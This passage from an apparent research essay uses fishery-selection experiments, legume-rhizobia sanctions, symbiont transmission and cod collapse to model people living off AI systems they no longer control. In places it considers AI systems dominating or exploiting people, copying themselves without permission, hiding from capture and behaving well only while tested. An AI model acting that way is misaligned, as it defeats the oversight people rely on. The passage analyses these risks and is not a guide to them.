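The model tracks the physical security, trust and social legitimacy of every person and AI system, along with each AI system's development. These all change in whichever direction raises a single score fastest. The score rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development, and falls with conflict. If the restraints on the system, including governance, are stronger than the mutual reinforcement between people and AI, the score has only one peak, and all the tracked quantities move toward it.

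A version with just two quantities shows why. Let x be how well people are doing and y how well AI is doing, and suppose they change at rates of

1 − x + 0.5y for people, and 1 − y + 0.5x for AI.

Each would settle at 1 without the other. Together they both settle at 2, wherever they start.

This result depends on people and AI both climbing the same score, which forces AI's effect on people to equal people's effect on AI. So the model assumes from the start that AI cannot gain from people while harming them, which rules out parasitism. If AI took from people instead, the first rate would become 1 − x − 0.5y. The two would still settle into a stable state, but with AI at 1.2 and people at 0.4, less than the 1 they had alone.

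The proof also treats governance as fixed. Maintaining it takes no resources, and AI cannot weaken it. The proof includes no competing AI lineages, so unhelpful systems cannot displace helpful ones. Lo and Zhao get their more pessimistic results by relaxing these assumptions.

Chakraborty also simulated a simpler system that falls outside the proof's conditions because its outcome depends on its starting point. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI and 7 percent to a state with little benefit. Starting with less developed AI usually led to coexistence, while starting with more developed AI usually led to domination.

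In a separate simulation without any governance, Chakraborty's index of coexistence fell from 0.991 to 0.320, and people lost most of their ability to sustain themselves. This case is more relevant to people who have already lost control of AI, and its outcome is close to the decline that Lo and Zhao predict.

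## Experiments: harvested fish and partners no longer needed

These models all assume that a population changes when something outside it affects which members reproduce. Biologists can test this on fish, plants, bacteria and viruses, which reproduce fast enough for them to observe the change. None of these organisms plans ahead, so the experiments show what copying does by itself, without anything an intelligent partner might add.

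### Culling the biggest fish

In 1998 the marine scientist David Conover started a simulated fishery in laboratory tanks at Stony Brook University in New York, using the Atlantic silverside, a small fish that produces one generation a year. Salinas, Perez and colleagues (2012) describe the design in *The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection*. The team raised six populations, measured the fish at 190 days and removed 90 percent of them. In two populations only the smallest tenth survived to breed, as in a fishery that takes big fish. In another two only the largest tenth survived, and in the last two the team chose the survivors at random.

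Conover and Stephan Munch, then a graduate student, published the results in 2002. Stony Brook University's *A fish eye view of management through an evolutionary lens* (2002) presents them as challenging fishery plans that ignore evolution. Zimmer (2003) reported that after four generations without their largest members, the fish were genetically programmed to grow only half as large. These populations gave the heaviest catches at first, then evolved to yield less than the randomly culled ones. Populations that lost their smallest fish did the opposite.

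The randomly culled populations also lost 90 percent of their members every generation, so the shrinkage came from which fish the team removed, not how many. The standard harvest equations include only the number of fish removed.

Breeders predict this kind of change with a simple formula,

R = h²S.

S is the difference between the average trait value of the animals that breed and that of their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change. Salinas and colleagues cite an average heritability of 0.31 from eight studies of fish traits such as age at maturity. At that heritability, if the survivors of a cull are 10 mm shorter than average, the next generation will be about 3 mm shorter. A program that copies itself exactly has a heritability close to 1, so its copies would show nearly the full difference. But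 exact copying creates no new variants, so once the best existing one had taken over, change would stop until an error or a deliberate redesign produced a better one.

Fish species respond differently to selection on body size. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size*, wild-caught medaka, a small freshwater fish, responded to selection for large bodies but not for small ones. Zebrafish responded more weakly than silversides. After an experiment removed the largest 75 percent of zebrafish for five generations, adults were 7.2 percent smaller than those from populations that had lost their smallest members. They also matured 15 days earlier and laid 38.6 percent fewer eggs. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* gives the milder cull as one possible reason for the weaker response.

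The same zebrafish became less bold and explored less, which would probably make them harder to catch with traps or hooks. When the researchers put the measured changes into a population model, the population grew faster if fishing continued and recovered more slowly if it stopped. So adapting to a harvest can help the population while making each animal less valuable to the people who live off it.

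### Slow and partial recovery

Conover at first expected the silversides to stay small because, he told Zimmer, natural selection for large fish is far milder than the selection that commercial fishing imposes. To test this, his team bred the populations for five more generations and culled fish at random from every population.

The fish recovered about half of the size they had lost. *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations* (van Dijk, Sadler and colleagues, 2024) reports that fish from the populations that had lost their largest members had been 12 mm shorter than the controls, and that the gap shrank to 6 mm. Science News Explores' *Bringing fish back up to size* gives Conover's estimate that a full recovery would take at least twelve generations, which is twelve years for silversides. Most heavily fished species take three to seven years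 to produce a generation, so National Geographic's *Human-induced evolution reverses for shrunken fish once fishing stops* puts the equivalent at 30 to 80 years. It adds that fishers usually select much less harshly than Conover did, and that wild populations may recover much more slowly than his captive ones.

Traits other than size had also changed, and Salinas and colleagues measured several of them after the random culls. The survival of young larvae had returned to normal. Eggs had partly recovered, but their volume still differed by 13 percent between the two sets of size-culled populations. The number of vertebrae and the rate at which fish ate had not recovered. Salinas and colleagues suggest that traits recovered when natural selection acted on them strongly, as it does on the survival of larvae.

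Zebrafish had longer to recover, with five generations of culling followed by ten without. By the end, fish from populations culled of their largest members were as big as fish from populations culled of their smallest. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that the changes are reversible. But the controls, which were culled at random, were still 6.4 percent longer than either group. Both kinds of selective culling may have had some lasting effect, or the controls may have had more variation for natural selection to act on.

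Fish recover once the fishing stops because bigger females usually lay more eggs, which puts small fish at a disadvantage. Defences against people might be a much smaller disadvantage for AI systems. Suppose machines evolved to encrypt everything they made because people kept taking it. If encryption used a thousandth of their electricity, a variant without it would gain an advantage of at most about a tenth of a percent per generation after people gave up, so the encryption could persist for thousands of generations after the harvest ended.

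### How soybeans punish their bacteria

Soybeans, clover and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small lumps on their roots called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply. One plant usually houses several strains, so a strain that took carbon but supplied no nitrogen ought to spread at the expense of the others.

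The plant cannot direct its bacteria or reliably keep bad strains out. It can only react to what they do once inside. People who live by exchange with systems they do not control are therefore more like the plant than like a fisher.

In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans punish bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen. They replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained only traces of nitrogen, so the bacteria could supply the plant with only about 1 percent of the normal amount. All the bacteria belonged to one strain, so genetic differences could not explain the results.

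The team ran the test on whole plants, on plants whose roots they had divided between two chambers, and on single nodules:

| Part without nitrogen | Sample | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Whole root system | 11 pairs of plants | About three months |
| Half the root system | 12 plants | Five weeks |
| One nodule | 6 repeat experiments | Ten days |

At every scale, bacteria that supplied nitrogen ended up more numerous than bacteria that did not. Failing to supply it roughly halved the bacteria's reproductive success. Bacteria that had supplied nitrogen also survived better during five months in sand afterwards.

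The plants probably punished the bacteria by limiting their oxygen. Within 48 hours, nodules without nitrogen had become less permeable to oxygen, and the level inside had dropped. It is unlikely that the bacteria were simply short of nitrogen themselves, because Kiers and her colleagues calculated that even 1 percent of the normal supply would have let the bacteria quadruple their numbers in ten days.

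Other experiments have given mixed results. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* reports no sign of sanctions in soybeans that received both a normal strain and a mutant that could not fix nitrogen. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) found that plants recognized good partners early but did not reward them later with bigger nodules. By contrast, *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (Chen, Raisin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a relative of alfalfa does inhibit cheats. The study used both mutant bacteria and argon, and it links the inhibition to the plant repressing the functions that support the partnership and switching on its defences.

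Part of the difficulty is that a plant sanctions whole nodules. In Kiers's experiment, each nodule held a single strain. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that nodules with several strains are common in annual lupines in the field, so a cheat may be able to hide among better partners. The paper also raises the possibility that bacteria manipulate the plant's chemistry so that they do well whether or not they help. Sanctions require identifying which partner failed, and buyers would have the same problem with AI agents that have no lasting identity.

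### Small shortfalls

A bacterium that withholds a little nitrogen is harder to detect than one that withholds everything. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that sanctions must respond to even small differences if slightly worse partners could gain by diverting resources to themselves. Ely and Szentes' machines escaped because buyers ignored small differences, reacting only to readings above a limit.

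Soybeans seem to punish bacteria more severely the less nitrogen they supply, according to experiments by Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) in *Measured sanctions*, which found that the plants detect the amount. Suppose the punishment is proportional, so that a bacterium that withholds all its nitrogen loses half its descendants and one that withholds 2 percent loses 1 percent. Withholding less then reduces the penalty and the gain at the same rate, so if large-scale cheating brings no net benefit, small-scale cheating doesn't either.

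Random measurement errors would also matter less, since they would average out. People who could not direct AI systems might therefore do better by adjusting the electricity they supply in proportion to what they receive than by cutting off only obvious cheats. They would still have to measure the right thing, and they might have to judge advice or software that only looks useful, whereas a soybean responds to the nitrogen it needs.

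### Decades of free nitrogen

Legumes get nitrogen from bacteria, and nitrogen fertiliser gives them another source. At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, researchers have fertilised some plots for decades and left neighbouring ones alone. In 2015 Dylan Weese, Katy Heath, Jennifer Lau and others compared bacteria from the two sets of plots.

*Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* (University of Illinois) describes a study of six fields, each with one plot that had received nitrogen for more than two decades and another that had never received any. The team isolated bacteria from legume nodules in both plots and gave them to plants in a greenhouse. *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia* (Gordon, Klinger and colleagues, 2016) puts the collection at 63 strains. Plants with bacteria from the fertilised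 plots grew 17 to 30 percent less and contained less chlorophyll. Both sets of plots held the same families of bacteria, so the bacteria themselves had evolved into worse partners.

A later experiment at the station found a bigger loss. For *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (2026), Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues took 48 soil cores in 2022, after 33 years of fertilising. They added soil from the cores to pots of clover that received no nitrogen. After eight weeks, clover with soil from the fertilised plots weighed 55 percent less above ground.

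Whole soil did more harm than isolated bacteria because clover's bacterial partners had become scarcer as well as lower in quality. Clover's main partner was about a third as common in the fertilised field soil. A low-quality version of the genes for the partnership was more than 28 times as common in the nodules of plants that received that soil. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the loss to each change, but that split is uncertain. Their estimate was larger for scarcity (0.44 standard deviations) than for quality (0.25), and the estimate for quality fell just short of statistical significance.

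The cause is also less certain than the result. *Ecological genomics of mutualism decline in nitrogen-fixing bacteria* (Klinger, Lau and Heath, 2016) reports genetic evidence that the nitrogen-rich environment was a strong selective force. But GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* points out that fertiliser also makes other plants grow taller, which leaves less light for legumes and so fewer of them. The bacteria may have become worse partners because clover stopped punishing bad ones, or because there was too little clover to affect their evolution. Lau told the LTER Network, which includes the Michigan station, that only further experiments could show whether the bacteria would improve again without fertiliser.

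If the clover stands for people and the bacteria for AI systems, then fertiliser stands for savings, or for a second set of machines that people still control. Fertilised clover could get by with bad partners, and the full harm appeared only when researchers planted clover without fertiliser. People with such reserves could likewise get by without checking the AI systems they did not control. They might discover how far those systems had drifted from serving them only when they came to rely on the systems.

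The bargaining models are about the opposite case, in which AI finds a substitute for people. The nearest parallel in the fields is the decline of the clover itself. Heath noted that where fertiliser runs off, legumes decline and other plants become more common. A grass that takes nitrogen straight from the soil gives no carbon to bacteria, so it can crowd out a clover plant that does. AI systems that still paid people for a service could be crowded out in the same way by systems that had never needed it.

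### How a partner gets to its next host

A virus or bacterium that lives inside another organism can spread from its host to the host's offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission, or to an unrelated host, which they call horizontal transmission.

Suppose one strain of a virus does not harm its host cell, which produces ten daughter cells that all carry the virus. A harsher strain cuts the number of daughter cells to five but releases particles that can infect twenty other cells. The mild strain ends up in ten cells either way, while the harsh strain ends up in five if there are no other cells to infect and twenty-five if there are plenty.

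James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested this idea in 1991 with bacteria and a thread-shaped virus that can multiply without killing its host. When they let the virus pass only from a cell to its descendants, strains that did the host less harm took over. These strains lost their advantage when the virus could also infect new cells.

Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox found a similar effect in 2006 with algae that live inside jellyfish and feed them by photosynthesis. Forcing the algae to move between unrelated jellyfish selected for a shift to parasitism, according to *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities*. *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* reports a more recent experiment with bacteria that live in amoebae. Amoebae with vertically transmitted bacteria had a growth rate indistinguishable from that of uninfected ones, while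 those with horizontally transmitted bacteria grew about half as fast.

The pattern has exceptions. In *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (2016), Shapiro, Williams and Turner began with a virus that made its host bacteria grow faster. They ran 20 rounds of growth with 18 populations per treatment, and fresh, uninfected bacteria made up 0, 1, 50 or 100 percent of the hosts at the start of each round. More chances to infect new hosts should have made the virus less helpful, but the fastest-growing infected bacteria came from the 1 and 50 percent treatments.

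However, the viruses from those treatments no longer helped the original strain of bacteria. The bacteria that had evolved alongside the viruses seem to have adapted to them. People and AI systems might adapt to each other in the same way, so that a community that had long lived off AI did well while the same systems harmed newcomers. The experiment provides less evidence about purely vertical transmission, because the team could no longer recover any virus from 15 of the 18 populations without added hosts.

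Theory helps explain the exceptions. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* argues that vertical transmission works mainly by filling a host with close relatives. A bacterium that helps its host then also helps copies of itself, instead of using its resources to produce a benefit that rival strains share. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* shows that horizontal transmission can even favour helpfulness, for instance when hosts choose partners that help them. In both cases, a partner stays useful as long as being useful leaves it with more descendants.

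### From harmful to helpful

Selection can also make a harmful organism beneficial. *Candida albicans* is a fungus that lives in the human gut and can cause dangerous infections elsewhere in the body. Tso and colleagues in Singapore passed it repeatedly through the guts of mice (2018 paper, described in A*STAR's *Against gut instinct*). Some of the resulting strains had lost their main program for causing disease. They also protected mice against various other infections, in some cases within a day, by putting the immune system on alert.

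The fungus's protection of mice was a by-product of its evolving to live in the gut, where traits that help it invade other tissue can be a handicap. *Adaptive evolution of Candida albicans through modulating TOR signaling* notes that mutants lacking either of two genes that regulate the fungus's growth into threads outcompeted normal strains in the gut but were less dangerous in the bloodstream.

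*Evolving Towards Mutualism* (Gitig, 2010) describes a bacterium that normally causes plant disease but evolved in the laboratory to enter the root hairs of a legume, as rhizobia do. To be useful to the plant, a bacterium that enters the root must also supply nitrogen.

AI systems could become harmless or useful by a similar accident, if whatever helped them spread also happened to suit people. People living off what the systems left over would depend on such accidents. Nothing would preserve the benefit if the systems found a better way to spread, because benefiting people would never have been the reason they spread.

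### What carries over to software

Selection can occur even without genes, provided that copies differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates. Self-copying AI systems could meet all three conditions. Suppose people can easily capture half the machines in a population and cannot capture the rest, and they take a tenth of the easy ones in each generation. If the two kinds otherwise multiply equally and the total stays constant, the easy ones will make up less than 1 percent of machines after 44 generations. The catch per generation will have dropped from 5 percent of the stock to about a tenth of a percent, even though the stock has not shrunk. Selection alone could therefore produce the falling catchability that the harvest models left out.

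Conover's results suggest that people could partly remedy this by changing what they take. His fish grew larger when he removed the small ones. If people captured the least useful machines and spared the most useful, their harvest would select for usefulness. They could do that only if the most useful machines were not also the easiest to catch, and if people could leave them alone even in a bad year.

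The transmission experiments are more troubling for people who have lost control. Software that runs only on a town's own computers, and gets more of them only when the town prospers, spreads much like a vertically transmitted partner. An uncontrolled system that can copy itself to any computer it reaches is closer to the harsher virus. Helpfulness could still be an advantage if owners admitted only helpful programs, but not for a system that could get in without permission.

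Foresight is the largest difference between these organisms and capable AI. Fish populations become shy over generations as the bold fish are caught, whereas an AI system could anticipate capture and hide before losing any machines. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave well until it was over, while rhizobia cannot tell that a scientist has replaced their air with argon. Foresight could also help people. A system that expected to need repairs in ten years might keep helping people through years when natural selection would have favoured neglecting them.

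Redesign would also remove limits that slow evolution. A silverside cannot evolve a new way of feeding in five generations. A soybean cannot build a substitute for its bacteria, but AI systems could set out to build one for whatever people supply. Bacteria come closest to such redesign when they exchange ready-made sets of genes. The genes that govern clover's partnership with bacteria often sit on small loops of DNA that can move from one bacterium to another, so a bad version can spread without each strain having to evolve it separately.

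The soybean's sanctions are fast, restricting a nodule's oxygen within two days when the nodule can last for months. People would usually need longer to notice a shortfall, agree on its cause and cut off the supply. If a generation of software lasted a day and an inspection took a year, 365 generations would pass before the first penalty.

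## The comparative record: how partnerships between species end

Experiments on partnerships between species last a few decades at most, but some partnerships are hundreds of millions of years old. Biologists compare living species to find out what became of those.

In a 2006 review, *Pathways to mutualism breakdown*, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms described three ways a mutualism can end: a partner turns parasitic, a partner goes back to living independently, or the partnership ends in extinction. Some parasitic moths descend from moths that pollinated their host plants, and some free-living fungi descend from fungi that lived with algae as lichens. Examples of extinction are much harder to find because the evidence comes mainly from survivors.

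### Working backwards from living species

Biologists use genetic differences to build a family tree of living species, label each species by how it lives, and infer how their ancestors lived. The simplest method, parsimony, picks the history with the fewest changes.

Suppose A and B are sister species of bacteria, and C, D and E are increasingly distant relatives. Only A helps its host, and the other four are parasites. A single change explains this pattern if their common ancestor was a parasite, but at least three are needed if it helped its host. Parsimony therefore favors a parasitic ancestor. Other methods also estimate how quickly each kind of change happens.

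If a sixth species, F, had once helped its host, then turned parasitic, killed off the host species and died out with it, the tree of living species would look the same. The tree would also not show any change that a lineage later reversed, unless some relative had kept the intermediate way of life.

### How often partners leave or turn parasitic

*Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, 2011) applied parsimony to 350 kinds of bacteria from 20 major groups. *Evolutionary origins and diversification of proteobacterial mutualists* (Sachs, Skophammer and colleagues, 2013) used an evolutionary tree of 405 kinds, nearly all from one large group, the Proteobacteria. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) studied a partnership between plants and fungi that grow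 in their roots and supply phosphorus.

| Sample | Changes into mutualism | Partner turned parasitic | Partner left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 bacteria | About 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 405 bacteria | 38 | 2 | 3 |
| 3,736 seed plants | Ancestral state | Not counted | About 25 |

In the larger bacterial sample, estimates of the number of changes from mutualism to parasitism range from two to seven, depending on the method. In the two best-supported cases, the bacteria cause plant diseases, and their ancestors probably acquired genes for attacking plants from other bacteria. The three departures are less certain, and Sachs and colleagues could not rule out that there were none.

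Departures are easier to find in closer studies. The 2011 paper also examined 14 well-known partnerships individually and found departures in four. Those that left were bacteria that light up squid, protect ants' fungus gardens with antibiotics, live in the guts of stinkbugs or supply legumes with nitrogen. All four kinds already spent much of their lives outside a host. *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* gives a likely reason: adapting to life outside can make a bacterium worse at living with its host. AI systems that did most of their business with one another might similarly lose whatever made them useful to people, even if they gained nothing by harming them.

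### Plants that dropped their fungi

The partnership between plants and these root fungi has lasted more than 350 million years, and most plants still have it. Werner and colleagues found that plants stayed without the fungi for long only if they had another way to get nutrients. Pines switched to a different kind of fungus more than 200 million years ago. Other plants partnered with nitrogen-fixing bacteria, ate insects, took nutrients from other plants or grew dense clusters of fine roots.

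Some plants found a substitute for their fungi while they still had them and then lost the fungi, perhaps because keeping both used more resources than it returned. Others lost the fungi first and evolved a substitute soon afterwards. Plants with neither seem to have died out or gone back to the fungi, since all the surviving cases in the reconstruction were less than 30 million years old.

That last finding is open to dispute. *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants* cites a date of 88 to 97 million years ago for the loss in the cabbage family, one of the groups that seemed to have no substitute. Either plants can manage alone for much longer than Werner and colleagues thought, or the cabbage family has a substitute that biologists overlooked. At least one member of the family gets phosphorus from an unrelated fungus.

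A species may also leave a partnership because its partner is too scarce to rely on. *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability*, a study of plants that house ants, suggests that changes in the relative numbers of plants and ants often break up the less specialized partnerships. An outside species can also break up a partnership. Bedwell and colleagues cite studies in which invading ants disrupted one between African acacia trees and the ants that live on them. The equivalent for people would be helpful AI systems losing out to others that had never dealt with people.

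Plants have dropped their root fungi about 25 times, but the fungi could survive this because 80 to 90 percent of plant species still partner with them. People would be in a worse position if all the AI systems they lived off replaced them with the same substitute at once, as might happen if the systems shared software.

### Why the counts can mislead

In the larger bacterial sample, 25 lineages changed from parasitism to mutualism and only two changed back. These counts alone don't show that mutualism is easier to enter than to leave, because they also depend on how many lineages could have made each change. If 1,000 parasitic lineages and 80 mutualist ones all had the same 2.5 percent chance of switching, we would expect 25 parasites to become mutualists and two mutualists to become parasites.

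Sachs and colleagues estimated that mutualist lineages died out faster than they split into new ones, so mutualism persisted among these bacteria only because other lineages kept evolving it. Once they allowed for differences in how fast lineages split and died out, they no longer found a significant difference between the two rates of switching. They were cautious about the extinction estimates, which are hard to make from living species alone.

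If mutualist lineages do die out quickly, mutualism can still last much longer than any particular partnership. This would help explain why helpful bacteria are common, but it is less reassuring for people, who would not benefit if their own partnership with AI failed and some other species later formed a better one.

Harmful partnerships may also disappear before anyone can count them. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* includes a case in which a plant and a fungus each take a nutrient they don't need because the other one does. Individuals that do more damage have a short-term advantage, so the damage escalates until both populations die out. A tree of living species would not show this. The 2011 paper offers two explanations for the near absence of changes from mutualism to parasitism. Mutualisms may be robust, or those that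 turn parasitic may not last.

### Are mutualisms sturdier than theory suggests?

The ecologist Megan Frederickson argued in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that partnerships between species are generally stable. Theory has long predicted that cheats should spread and ruin this cooperation, yet biologists have few good examples of it happening. Partners that do a poor job are easy to find, but they might simply be unhealthy or badly matched to their hosts, in which case they gain nothing and will not spread. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) reviewed the evidence and found very little sign that low-quality partners benefit from giving less.

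Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues found better evidence of cheating two years after Frederickson's paper. For *Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia* (2019), they studied nitrogen-fixing bacteria and a small wild legume across about 530 miles of California. Some strains gave the plant almost nothing and did better inside it than strains that helped. UC Riverside (2019) described the study as the first to find cheats in natural populations and show that natural selection favours them.

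A follow-up, *Recurrent mutualism breakdown events in a legume rhizobia metapopulation* (2020), tested 85 strains on the same legume. Six formed nodules but did not help the plant grow, and six more formed no nodules. The strains' family tree suggested that bacteria had stopped helping three or four times and had lost the ability to form nodules five times. These failures rarely appear in a tree of all bacteria, but they occurred repeatedly among the partners of this one legume species.

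Frederickson's main point still holds, because the partnership did not collapse. The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (2020) points out that a strong majority of the strains found near the plant still helped it, which suggests that the plant controls its partners fairly well. It adds that sampling near roots could miss strains that had left to live in the soil.

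Control of this kind may be why so many partnerships look stable, but a host can use it only if it keeps good and bad partners apart. The 2011 paper describes a survey of 124 species of stinkbug, some of which have small gut pouches that can house different bacteria separately. The partnership with one group of helpful bacteria had evolved only in species with pouches. Some species had pouches but no partnership, so the pouches may be necessary but are not enough. People who lived off AI systems they could not tell apart or cut off would resemble the stinkbugs without pouches, which never formed the partnership.

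### Being left and being exploited

A mutualism can end because one partner leaves or because it becomes a parasite, and these endanger the other partner in different ways. Suppose people had 100 units of goods a year before AI, have 140 with its help, and have neglected their own farms and factories so badly that they could produce only 60 without it. If the AI systems leave and take nothing with them, people fall to 60 and can rebuild toward 100. If the systems stay and take what people make, people may also fall to 60, but they can't rebuild, and they may have only 50 the next year.

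Abandonment and exploitation also call for different precautions. People who fear being abandoned should keep up the skills and equipment to manage alone, although the fertilised clover suggests that a partner may get worse while they have something else to rely on. People who fear exploitation need a way to withhold something from the systems or keep them out. Large food stores help people survive abandonment but may attract exploitation.

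For people, being abandoned by AI systems could be much like being exploited by them. A bacterium that leaves a legume's root goes back to living in the soil, where it does not compete with the plant for light. AI systems that stopped dealing with people would still need land and electricity, and if they took these from people, they would do harm even if they had no use for anything people made. Bacteria seem to leave their partners more often than they turn parasitic, but that is less reassuring for people if the AI systems that leave still compete with them.

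### Unequal partners that stayed together

The best-known lasting partnership between very unequal parties is between our cells and their mitochondria. Mitochondria release energy from food and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes later moved to the cell's nucleus, and Mohseni notes that this put the host cell in control of them. He also cites domestication, in which one partner gains a large influence over how the other reproduces.

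The 2011 paper calls the general process "symbiont capture". Bacteria that can pass only from a parent to its offspring live in small, isolated populations. They build up harmful mutations, lose genes they would need outside the host and have little chance of getting replacements from other bacteria, so eventually they cannot leave. Hosts seem to drive the process, since they gain a reliable partner. Some female stinkbugs, for instance, have an organ that puts the right bacteria on their eggs.

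People would not be the host in this comparison, because the host controls how its partner copies itself, and people would have lost that control over AI systems. If AI were the host, people would be the mitochondria and might last a very long time, but only as dependents whose numbers and abilities suited the AI. *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* calls for more research on partnerships in which one side depends more than the other, so biologists may not yet know how typical mitochondria are.

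Even mitochondria can be replaced. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, has no mitochondria at all, although its ancestors did. It lives where there is little oxygen and can get energy by breaking down sugar without them. Mitochondria usually also play an essential part in making the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need, but *Monocercomonoides* makes these with genes that its ancestors acquired from bacteria. That substitute allowed it to lose the mitochondria its lineage had kept for more than a billion years.

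This is a single case, and nearly all other complex cells still have mitochondria or some remnant of them. But it fits the pattern in plants, where even very old partnerships ended once one side could get the same service elsewhere.

### Could people and AI merge?

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that people and AI could become so interdependent that natural selection would act on the combination as a single individual. This happened to mitochondria and their host cells. Such a change would remove much of the danger that one partner would exploit the other, because neither could leave more descendants by doing so.

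*On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* describes an argument by van Baalen and Jansen that partners are unlikely to give up their "evolutionary sovereignty" unless their interests align completely. They thought complete alignment was impossible if either partner spends part of its life cycle outside the partnership. By that argument, an uncontrolled AI system that can copy itself to any computer it reaches would be unlikely to give up its sovereignty.

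A merger might also be lopsided. By biologists' definition, partners in a major evolutionary transition lose the ability to reproduce independently, but according to the 2011 paper, often only the smaller partner does. If people could no longer have children without AI, while AI could still copy itself without people, people would have given up their independence without any guarantee that the partnership would last.

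### The argument from nature

The argument from nature on the Effective Altruism Forum is based on three common outcomes between species with conflicting goals: cooperation, avoidance and indifference. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops. They swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and they rarely think about plankton. On this argument, AI's greater abilities would not change the odds of these outcomes, because whatever makes it easier to wipe people out also makes it easier to cooperate with them or avoid them.

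Survivorship bias could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 1,000 pairs of species meet, half of them peaceful and half destructive. Every million years, extinction ends 1 percent of the remaining peaceful pairs and 50 percent of the remaining destructive ones. After ten million years, about 452 peaceful pairs remain and probably no more than one destructive pair. A naturalist who surveyed them would conclude that species almost always get along, although half of the original meetings went badly.

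The bias is probably only part of the explanation. Bacteria did evolve from parasites into mutualists many times, and biologists have watched laboratory populations become less harmful. But the argument also depends on which pairs it counts. Most species either never meet or need different things, so adding plankton to the sample raises the share of peaceful outcomes but is little evidence about two parties that need the same land.

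The standard for peaceful coexistence in this argument is also low. People kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes, but under the argument this is tolerable because mosquitoes as a group are in no danger. By that standard, people could lose most of their population and nearly all of their income to AI and still be coexisting peacefully with it.

The claim about ability is partly right. If exterminating jellyfish costs 100 and avoiding them costs 5 a year, extermination pays for itself in twenty years. Technology that makes both ten times cheaper does not change that. But harm from indifference does not depend on this choice. A species that clears ten times as much forest destroys roughly ten times as much habitat, whether or not it is hostile to the animals there. The animals that had to share their land with people as human numbers and technology grew would be a fairer sample than bees and plankton.

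## Field records: people and animals that live off what they do not steer

A family tree of living species can show that a partnership ended, but seldom why. Records from the past 150 years or so of people who lived off wild animals, and of animals that lived off people, are better for this because they often include counts, dates and a likely cause. They include cases of capture, exchange and leavings. Claims have only a human history, because animals do not own property or collect taxes.

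### The cod off Newfoundland

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, fell through the 1970s, recovered briefly in the 1980s and collapsed in the 1990s. Canada closed the main fishery from 1992 to 2024. Small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years, but people who had lived off the cod lost most of their catch.

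Overfishing was only part of the cause of the cod's decline. From the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing usually killed more of the older cod than all other causes combined. Around 1992 to 1994, natural mortality rose so high that about 92 percent of cod aged five or more would have died within a year even without fishing. The sea had been extremely cold, and the population of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991.

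The standard harvest model leaves this out because it treats the carrying capacity as fixed. In the earlier example, a healthy stock could sustain a yearly catch of 100 fish because it could replace up to 125. If a loss of food cuts the carrying capacity from 1,000 fish to 500, the stock can replace at most 62.5 a year, and the same catch of 100 wipes it out. People living off machines could make the same mistake if they kept taking as much after a chip shortage halved the number of machines that could keep running.

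The cod recovered slowly after the fishery closed. Fishing has killed fewer than one in twenty of the older cod each year since 2004, but the spawning stock grew strongly only between 2010 and 2016 and then stalled until 2024. Capelin have still not returned to their old numbers. A neighbouring stock, the northern Gulf cod, has done worse. ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* reports that this stock remains deep in the official "critical zone" and that Canada will allow no commercial fishery for it through the 2028–29 season.

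The Newfoundland stock is now officially in the "healthy zone". Its spawning fish weighed an estimated 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, up from 284,000 in 2022. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warns that it has lowered its benchmarks over successive assessments, so the stock's status has improved by more than its size alone would justify. Oceana Canada, a conservation group, argues in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* that the new status results largely from these changes. This probably overstates their effect, because the estimated stock nearly doubled in four years and both estimates come from the same assessment.

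The government raised the commercial catch limit to 59,000 tonnes in June 2026, which worried Oceans North (2026), another conservation group. According to the assessment, the stock has a 21 percent chance of shrinking by 2029 with no catch, 36 percent if total catches stay at the previous limit of about 43,000 tonnes, and 44 percent if they reach about 64,000 tonnes.

### What fisheries managers control

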